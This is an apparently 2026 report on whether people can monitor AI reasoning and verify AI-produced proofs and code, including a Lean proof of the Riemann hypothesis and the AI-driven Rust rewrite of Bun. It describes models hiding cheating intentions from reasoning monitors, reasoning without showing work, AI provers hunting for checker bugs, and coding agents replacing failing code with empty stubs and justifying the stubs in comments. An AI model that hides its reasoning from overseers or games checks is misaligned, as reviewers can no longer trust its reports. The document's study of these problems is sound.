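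*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) reports this effect at OpenAI. When training penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. Anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. The researchers recommend against strong direct pressure on a model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026) cite this work in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* and list penalties on particular content in the reasoning among the practices that make monitoring harder.

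When a model's written reasoning gets worse, it is more likely to leave out steps than to contain sentences that are hard to read, so legibility scores alone are a poor safeguard. A grader can notice a missing step only if the remaining text doesn't lead to the answer.

Keeping the reasoning out of the grading doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental grading of the reasoning among several reported causes of lost monitorability. Another is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so habits it learns in training for the answer can spread to the reasoning.

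Anwar and colleagues' second round of training does act on the reasoning, but the reward doesn't come from a monitor. A chain of thought scores well if the model's output follows from it more clearly than from other chains of thought for the same question, so leaving out the decisive step would normally lower the reward. This seems safer than rewarding reasoning that makes a good impression, though the researchers acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't get better at manipulating its reasoning.

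### Less reasoning on the page

The outlook at the end of 2025 was fairly good. OpenAI had tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful loss, though it warned that larger runs might have different results.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Davies and Bearman quote this in their review of developers' disclosures. They also quote Google's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors but that its reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". So a model's reasoning can stay readable while becoming less useful for monitoring.

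The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, published its own results on 2 December 2026 in a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), and a short summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026). AISI concluded that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

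One of those properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. The institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The estimated limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The article also reports that recent models are better at following instructions to leave things out of their reasoning, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Those tests used explicit instructions, and the institute gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

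The 40-minute result weakens an assumption behind the scores for legibility and coverage, which is that the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. Emmons and colleagues used difficult questions because a model can't solve them without writing out its reasoning. On an easy question, the written reasoning may be a justification that played no part in producing the answer. As models become able to solve harder problems without writing out the steps, more questions become easy in this sense. A model could then write a clear and complete derivation, get full marks on both scores, and have found the answer some other way. As with a translator's proof, the derivation would support the answer but reveal little about how the model reached it.

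OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines the causes. The better a model predicts text after pretraining, the more it can work out without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

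If that is right, developers can't preserve monitorability merely by not penalising what models write in their reasoning. A LessWrong commentary, *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that OpenAI attributes the decline in Astra's monitorability to greater capability, and not to its architecture or any direct pressure on its reasoning. The commentary objects that OpenAI ignored another possible cause, since pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning. It also considers OpenAI's explanation more worrying, because a decline that comes with capability will continue unless someone finds a way to improve monitorability directly.

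Developers' public statements about preserving readable reasoning consist of plans and appeals. In 2025 OpenAI called on researchers across the industry to preserve monitorability for as long as possible, and said it would use its evaluations to inform decisions about models and data. Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Google's Anca Dragan, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. None of these statements sets a minimum level of readability or specifies how much extra computation a company would use to maintain it.

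Reporting is voluntary too. Davies and Bearman propose that developers disclose five things, including a legibility score and enough access for outsiders to check the reasoning. Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported on all five, but no single company has. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the paper that asked developers to report reductions in visible reasoning. OpenAI reported the decline in Astra's visible reasoning but still released the model.

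## The Riemann hypothesis proof that a computer checked and people cannot yet read

People do not have to follow a model's reasoning if a program can confirm the result. The largest test of this so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies mathematics step by step. A four-page note came with it, but no paper. The next day, in the joint statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that develop Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

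The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any number x from 2,657 upwards is below (√x × log x)/(8π), which is about 550 for a million. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to nearly all complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Alpöge's library also proves the same for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

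*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length, but the note only hints at the method. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar statement about functions, which relies on a function being zero several times over at the same point, as x² is at 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude instead used a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. To handle primes up to X, it proposed a chain of length √X, which means a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

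*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the argument had run to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026).

### What Lean checks

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, which describes a kind of object, and treats a proof as a program that produces an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a program that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in the opposite order. If the program returned the proof of A twice, the output would have the wrong type and Lean would reject it.

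Authors rarely write such programs in full. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that they instead write commands called tactics, from which Lean builds the complete program. A small trusted part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that program against a fixed set of logical rules. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasively it is written. If the kernel has no bugs, it is sound in the strict sense, meaning that no prover can make it accept a false statement.

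But the kernel only shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. People still have to check the axioms, the statement and the definitions it uses.

The axioms are the easiest part to check. Anyone could add the Riemann hypothesis to Lean as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, so checkers make Lean list every axiom that a theorem relies on. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Alpöge's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third makes equivalent objects equal once a proof has grouped them.

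The statement, which takes one line of Mathlib, is that for every complex number s, if zeta of s is 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The number 1 is excluded explicitly because the ordinary zeta function has no value there, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, described the statement and the underlying theory of zeta functions more than a year before the proof, so the AI system that proved the theorem did not choose how it was stated.

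In other projects, people have to do this reading afterwards. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code for a theorem about interactive proofs. The kernel could not check whether the formal statement matched the published one, so the team and an author of the original paper read the statement and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's basic vocabulary, looking for weakened conclusions and extra assumptions.

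### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out how to judge such claims in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asks four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
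4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

His example for the first question is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will never accept a proof of it, so anyone trying to prove it would discover the mistake.

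A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to state that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2.

- **Intended:** for every N there is a p such that p > N, and p and p + 2 are both prime.
- **Written:** for every N there is a p such that, if p > N, then p and p + 2 are both prime.

The second version is easy to prove by always choosing p = 0. No natural number N is smaller than 0, so the condition "if p > N" never applies and there is nothing left to show. The kernel would be right to accept this proof, but the proof contains no fact about primes, so the headline "Twin primes, checked in Lean" would still be false.

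A Lean expert would spot this in seconds, but some statements are far longer. The Xena post mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The AI company Axiom Math has formally stated the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. That statement depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions within a library of more than 250,000 lines. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all those definitions carefully.

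He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that this statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. This reasoning rules out definitions that are too narrow, but not one so loose that it fits every group, because the theorem would then be trivial and could still be proved.

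### Compiling, comparing and looking for bugs

Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because compiling a Lean library can run any commands its author put in it.

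Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without errors on the day of its release, and dozens of others did the same. For later checks they used an export, a 62-gigabyte list of the proof's contents that has no code to run and so cannot interfere with the checker.

The third question arises because a library can redefine terms. Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could redefine "RiemannHypothesis" as "1 = 1". To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis without proving it and draws only on Mathlib. Two independent tools, one of them Reservoir's *Comparator*, then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Sutherland also checked that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

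The fourth question is whether the checker can be trusted. A bug in the kernel doesn't make the theorems it has already checked false, since a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger it. The danger is a prover that searches for anything the kernel will accept. AI systems trained on whether Lean accepts their proofs search this way, much like the sneaky provers in OpenAI's experiment with word problems.

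This had already happened in the summer of 2026, when people using AI tools found several soundness bugs in Lean (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026, *The Industrialization of Noise*). Lean accepted an AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1 eventually. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, also missed the error because it had the same flaw.

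Independent kernels help only as far as their mistakes differ. Slides from Lean (2026) argue for using many kernels, because a disagreement between two can reveal a bug that neither would catch alone. The Collatz case shows the limit of that approach. The checks on the Riemann proof went further, because two of the programs that accepted it, con-leche and con-ron, come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Somebody has to check that proof too, presumably with Lean, so some circularity remains. Still, a false proof would now have to get past several programs written in different languages, including two whose logic people have verified.

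At first, some of the checkers could neither accept nor reject the proof. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron did not support one of its constructions, and lean4lean reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files. The acceptance rule counts these results as "undefined", so the proof would have failed with those versions and that step limit. It passed after Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche and raised lean4lean's limit. The newer con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds to accept the whole proof.

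### OpenAI's 722 papers

Few AI-written proofs have had this much scrutiny. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to Torres. About 45% included some Lean code. OpenAI described 162 as machine-verified, probably by a stricter standard than the inclusion of some Lean code.

The Xena post shows that a paper can come with Lean code that does not prove its main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished. In mid-November, nobody had yet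 run all four tests on many of the papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Three of roughly 400 such papers is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors people had found in about five weeks.

Even a complete Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI had released a manuscript and a Lean proof as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Torres notes that the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof still proves the theorem, but a reader of the manuscript may be studying an argument that no program has checked. Alpöge's release did not have this problem because it included no manuscript.

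### From code to an explanation

On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked the proof and two other new AI-assisted results by how "digested" each was, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). He ranked the Riemann proof last. He put a readable proof about the Euler equations for frictionless fluids first and a Navier–Stokes proof by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster second. The Navier–Stokes proof has a clear strategy, but the paper still needs professional rewriting.

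On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on it. According to Torres, readers using AI models found problems in the draft and wrote to Vakil before the day was over.

| Work | What Lean has checked | What people can read |
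|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | The theorem | A readable paper |
| Navier–Stokes (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | The theorem | A rough paper with a clear strategy |
| Lech's conjecture (OpenAI) | One corollary | A paper |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge) | The theorem | A four-page note at release |
| Riemann hypothesis (Masullo) | Nothing | A 940-page draft with reported problems |

Writing a proof in English doesn't guarantee that people can read it either. In August, Alpöge had announced another result, about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, with a nearly 100-page paper written using Claude. The Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written."

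Alpöge had expected the Riemann proof to be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and five days later a rewrite proved the same five theorems in 112,827 lines. At one line a minute, the original would take a person about 145 working years to read, and the rewrite slightly less than one. A 265-page guide for human readers followed, but Fukui points out that it reduces the central inequality to thirteen assumptions that the guide itself does not prove. AI agents also wrote a commentary on each part of the shorter version, but no person had yet reviewed the commentary.

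The unit-distance problem suggests that people can make such a proof readable. Given n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart? For four points the answer is five, from two equilateral triangles that share a side. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n and stays below n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and mathematicians rewrote its argument in readable form.

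Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* presents Alpöge's one-page disproof of Erdős's formula, along with a Lean version. A formal disproof that people and AI produced together in July had 1.2 million lines, according to Lean's news page. A page written for mathematicians can cite known theorems, but a formal proof has to include any that Mathlib lacks, so its length is a poor guide to how hard the main idea is to explain. The Riemann proof, however, seems to need much more background. From an early look, Tao thought that it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast network of links between number theory and other fields, and he expected it to take some time to digest.

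### Does a proof have to give understanding?

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have argued since 1979 that people come to believe theorems through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing them. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, their response to OpenAI's October release, they argue that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". They give three reasons, and the Riemann proof is a good test of each.

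DeMillo and Lipton's first concern is that a formal specification may state the wrong theorem. Euler's formula relates the vertices, edges and faces of a solid: V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians needed about a century to work out which solids the theorem was about, and a formal statement written too early would have fixed the wrong definition. This is a serious worry for new concepts, but the Riemann hypothesis uses concepts that mathematicians settled long ago. Alpöge's proof is a counterexample to DeMillo and Lipton's other prediction, that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems.

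The second concern is regress, because the software that checks the proof must itself be checked. They are right that readers must still trust that software, but readers do not need to trust the model's hidden reasoning, because the kernel checks the finished proof however the model found it. They add that one false theorem in a shared library could make every later result built on that library worthless, because anything follows from a contradiction. The Riemann proof relies only on Mathlib, whose contributors review additions, but future proofs may well depend on layers of other AI-written libraries.

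DeMillo and Lipton's third objection is harder to answer. They argue that a verdict from Lean shows only whether a proof is verified and gives students no new technique. This underrates the verdict's usefulness. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's theorem removes this condition, although a slower method has done without it since 2002. DeMillo and Lipton reply that such conditional results are valid whether or not the hypothesis is true, but somebody who runs the test wants to know whether its answers are right. The rewrite and the guide show that the code also contains ideas, though extracting them takes a great deal of work.

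In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) accept that a Lean proof provides certainty, but they argue that a real solution must be a proof in two senses. It must be logical, so that a machine can check it, and intelligible, so that it gives people ideas they can share and build on. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping why the theorem was true. AI has made it possible to have the first without the second. They add that an inspiring argument with gaps can also block progress, because it discourages others from proving the result properly.

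In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede write that proof is special because anyone can in principle go back and check it without having to trust another person. The Riemann proof meets this standard better than they allow, since anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the fastest check in a few minutes without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic. However, the check does not explain why the theorem is true.

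Mathematicians also relied on trust long before AI. When Thomas Hales submitted his 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, the referees were reportedly "99% certain" it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales and his collaborators settled the matter with a formal proof completed in 2014. Fukui uses this history to argue that once people have fixed a statement, referees are no longer needed to establish whether its proof is correct. Human judgment is still needed to choose the statement beforehand and to work out afterwards why it is true.

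Fukui, a psychiatrist, learned this from one of his own papers, which was meant to show that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer declined to look for the error and suggested formalising the proof in Lean. To do this, Fukui had to write the last step as a separate claim, and he found that his manuscript did not prove it.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed requiring formal proofs for mathematical arguments written by AI. This would put the work of checking on whoever produces the argument. It partly answers DeMillo and Lipton's complaint that companies can generate papers at almost no cost while readers' attention stays scarce. Readers would still have to decide which of several hundred correct theorems deserve their attention. The Navier–Stokes case shows that someone would also have to check that the text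 and the code contain the same argument.

Lean's leaderboard for AI provers accepts any correct proof that passes the comparator, and explicitly does not measure whether the code is readable. Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang of Axiom Math similarly say in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026) that Lean files are meant to pass a type-checker, while papers are meant to convey ideas to people.

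The Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines on AI and mathematics that an interdisciplinary group drew up in June 2026, is more about how people do mathematics. Under the guidelines, they should follow the principles of open science and "affirm the humanity of authorship". De Toffoli and Duede report a widespread view that AI companies have ignored many of the guidelines. Alpöge's release is only partly open. The entire proof is public and anyone can rerun the checks, but the model that helped find it was internal to Anthropic, so outsiders could not repeat the discovery.

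Both sides could accept the same facts about the Riemann proof and still disagree about whether to call it a proof. The acceptance rule avoids that argument by depending on what a named evaluator can judge. If the rule requires a checkable output, and the evaluator consists of the proof checkers and the mathematicians who vetted the one-line statement, Alpöge's proof passes. If it requires a legible output, the evaluator is a person who reads the argument. In November 2026 nobody could read the whole argument, so the verdict is "undefined" and the rule rejects a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

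## Software written faster than people can read it

The mathematicians who accepted Alpöge's proof could rely on a one-line statement of what it proves. Most programs have no such statement. A web server has to respond correctly to millions of different requests, and nobody has written down all the correct responses. Software teams have therefore usually had a second person read new code before it goes into a product. In 2026 AI agents wrote some very large programs too fast for people to review them this way.

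In May, AI agents rewrote Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs outside a browser, in 11 days. By September, GitHub, the code-hosting company, had used agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding assistant. In both projects, the new program had to do what the old one did, but in a different programming language.

### What one engineer read

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Many of its crashes came from code that used memory after releasing it, or released it twice. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects most such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner translated the code into Rust with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he had reasons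 to want the experiment to succeed.

Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448. Two other copies reviewed the code that each copy wrote. The reviewers saw only the change and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, the compiler had accepted code that handed memory to another library to close later and then released it immediately, but the reviewers caught the error.

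The agents also took shortcuts when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile. They replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending these workarounds. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. This instruction resembles the acceptance rule, since the reviewers no longer had to decide whether a complicated excuse was valid.

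Sumner read the translation guide, monitored the agents' output, and compared much of the new code with the old side by side, though he does not claim to have read every line. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies and that the tests were running.

He did make the code easier to read by having the agents translate it almost line by line, so that anyone who understood the Zig version could follow the Rust version. But the result is not the Rust an expert would write from scratch. About 4% of the code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee correct use of memory, so for now Bun lacks some of the protection it wanted from Rust. Some of these blocks are unavoidable because Bun uses libraries written in C and C++, but Sumner expects to remove others as the team moves away from the literal translation.

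### The price of reading everything

The times in this table are based on an assumed reading speed of 300 lines an hour. Actual speed depends on the code and on how carefully someone reads. At 150 lines an hour the times double, and at 600 they halve.

| What to read | Lines | Hours | 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun's Zig code | 535,496 | 1,785 | 45 |
| Bun's Rust code in July 2026 | about 780,000 | 2,600 | 65 |
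| Both, side by side | about 1,315,000 | 4,385 | 110 |
| Only the unsafe blocks in the Rust code | about 27,000 | 90 | 2 |
| GitHub's Rust code | over 800,000 | 2,667 | 67 |

The AI bill for Bun was about $165,000 by the time the new code replaced the old in the project's main version. If we also assume that an engineer's hour costs $100, reading the Rust code once would add $260,000. Sumner estimates that writing it by hand would have taken three engineers a year, or roughly 150 working weeks. Even with 65 weeks of reading, the AI rewrite would have needed less than half that labour.

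If Bun could have found ten engineers who understood the code, they could have read it in six and a half weeks, well before the first stable release, which came 14 weeks after the merge. But the code kept changing, so the version they had read would have been out of date by the time they finished. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counts 15,800 changes by Bun's automated account in one month, about one every three minutes, day and night. He quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

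Reviewing the unsafe blocks is more realistic. One person could read them in just over two weeks, and the compiler has already ruled out most memory errors in the rest of the code. The reader would still have to look at some surrounding code, because an unsafe line can depend on a value calculated outside the block.

GitHub's project had more human reviewers and took longer. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that Stephen Toub led the work over about 14.5 weeks and that teammates reviewed it, but no human read all 800,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's own accounting, the AI cost about $120,000 and the project took roughly three weeks of his time. Reading all the code would have taken him 22 times as long.

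The agents replaced one component at a time while the rest of the old program kept running. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main code. The requests average more than 6,000 lines each, or about 21 hours of reading. Bun's users got the whole translation at once, but GitHub shipped 135 releases along the way, so if a new component misbehaved, the team had only a few recent changes to suspect.

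### Mistakes that got past the tests

Bun's tests were unusually well suited to checking a rewrite. They are written in TypeScript, which runs on Bun, so the same tests worked on the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. The new program passed the entire suite on all six platforms before it was merged, and nobody had deleted or skipped a test.

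By July, Sumner's team had nevertheless found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked before the rewrite and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a line that stops a program if some condition is false. This one also added a file to a list before checking the file's position. Zig runs such a line in every build, while Rust leaves it out of the builds that go to users. In those builds, the file was never added to the list, which broke live page updates for some developers, although everything worked in the team's own debugging builds.

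A person comparing the two versions could easily have approved that line, because they looked so alike that the error was hard to see. Reading the code would probably have caught another of the regressions. The Zig code stored long filenames in blocks of 2,048. The Rust code used blocks of 64, with a comment marking the number as a placeholder until a later phase, but nobody replaced it. The maximum fell from 8.4 million filenames to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the new limit. Two AI reviewers had examined every line, and the tests evidently never used that many filenames.

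After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review, also with an AI tool, and added continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds Bun's parsers large numbers of automatically generated inputs. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes on inputs nobody thought of, but it can't detect a wrong result that looks normal unless somebody has specified the right one.

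The release was late. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found in late July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release, and that unmerged proposals from its automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Lockwood also notes that the $165,000 doesn't seem to cover the computers that ran the tests, or any of the work after the merge. These are fair objections to describing the rewrite as finished in 11 days, but they don't show that the translation was bad, because the team was adding much else. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), which announced the release on 20 August, lists more than 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 newly passing tests from Node.js, the older toolkit that Bun aims to replace.

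Some users' programs broke anyway. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) describes four problems after an upgrade. In one, a command that used to return all the waiting data returned only the first piece, so a program that called it once lost the rest. Such changes can be deliberate corrections, and the log doesn't link them to the translation, but they show how programs can depend on details that no test checks.

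### Comparing the new program with the old

A test shows that a program gives an acceptable result in one situation that somebody thought of. When developers rewrite a program, the old version still runs, so they can give both versions the same input and check the new output against the old, without deciding in advance what the output should be.

Checking software by its output works best when the required output is exact. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used AI agents to move part of a JavaScript engine, the software that runs JavaScript code, from C++ to Rust. The developer required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port came to about 25,000 lines, took two weeks, and caused no regressions that the developer knew of.

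Live services are harder to compare. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes rewriting the system that customers' programs use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but users depended on quirks that no test covered. Anthropic therefore checked the new system against the old one, and teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

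Suppose two versions of a program agree on a million randomly chosen requests. If they differed on more than 3 requests in a million, the chance of seeing no difference in such a sample would be below 5%, since (1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.0498. But at that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still get 3,000 of them wrong.

The calculation also assumes that future requests resemble past ones, but an attacker deliberately chooses requests that nobody normally sends. If the new program gives away a password in response to one unusual 200-character message, testing it on a million ordinary requests will almost certainly not reveal the flaw. Comparing the new program with the old one measures how it does on typical inputs. It does not establish soundness in the sense used for verifiers, which concerns the worst input anyone can find.

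Comparison can't find mistakes that both versions share, either. Bun's translation copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and the error was found only because the smaller filename limit let real projects reach it. When a new program has a feature the old one lacked, there is nothing to compare that feature with. Engineer's Codex makes a similar point about software written from scratch, where people often discover what they want by trial and error.

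The Rust compiler's guarantees hold for every possible input, as Lean's do for a theorem, but they cover only particular properties, such as memory safety, and exclude code inside unsafe blocks. The compiler would accept a memory-safe program that sends every customer's invoice to the wrong address.

### Whether a maintainer would merge it

Passing tests is a poor guide to whether a program's maintainers would accept a change. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback, so the result is better evidence of the tests' limits than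 of what current agents can do.

The AI company Cognition designed a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems can already write correct code and that the open question is whether they write good code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the previous version is graded using hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria, including whether the change follows the project's conventions.

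Some criteria are blocking, so a change that fails any of them scores 0. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Suppose one change passes every blocking criterion and earns 70% of the points, while another would earn 95% but fails one. They score 70% and 0%, an average of 35%. An average of 45% therefore doesn't mean maintainers would merge 45% of the changes.

The new version puts more weight on thoroughness. If the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, a good agent should fix both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Grok 4.7 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. On the previous version, all four had scored between 47% and 55%.

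FrontierCode measures legibility only indirectly. Cognition wants agents to reuse existing components and follow a project's conventions partly so that people can understand the code, and a maintainer who can't follow a change is unlikely to want it. But the maintainers write their criteria in advance, and nobody measures how long a reader needs to understand a change or whether that reader would notice a mistake in it. Researchers could test this directly, much as OpenAI did with arithmetic, by giving reviewers correct and subtly incorrect changes with a time limit and counting how many of each they approve.

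Cognition's quality checks suggest that careful human review also misses a lot. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and the checks often found subtle problems in the original changes. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in code that a project had already accepted.

### Owning code and understanding it

Microsoft takes a more cautious approach with .NET, a widely used platform for building software, where a mistake can affect many programs. Its engineers write that they have "full ownership for everything we ship" and that AI has not changed their standards. In ten months, GitHub's coding agent proposed 878 changes to the main .NET repository, and the team merged 535 of them. The merged changes added over 95,000 lines, or about 180 each. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer can read a change of that size in a little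 over half an hour.

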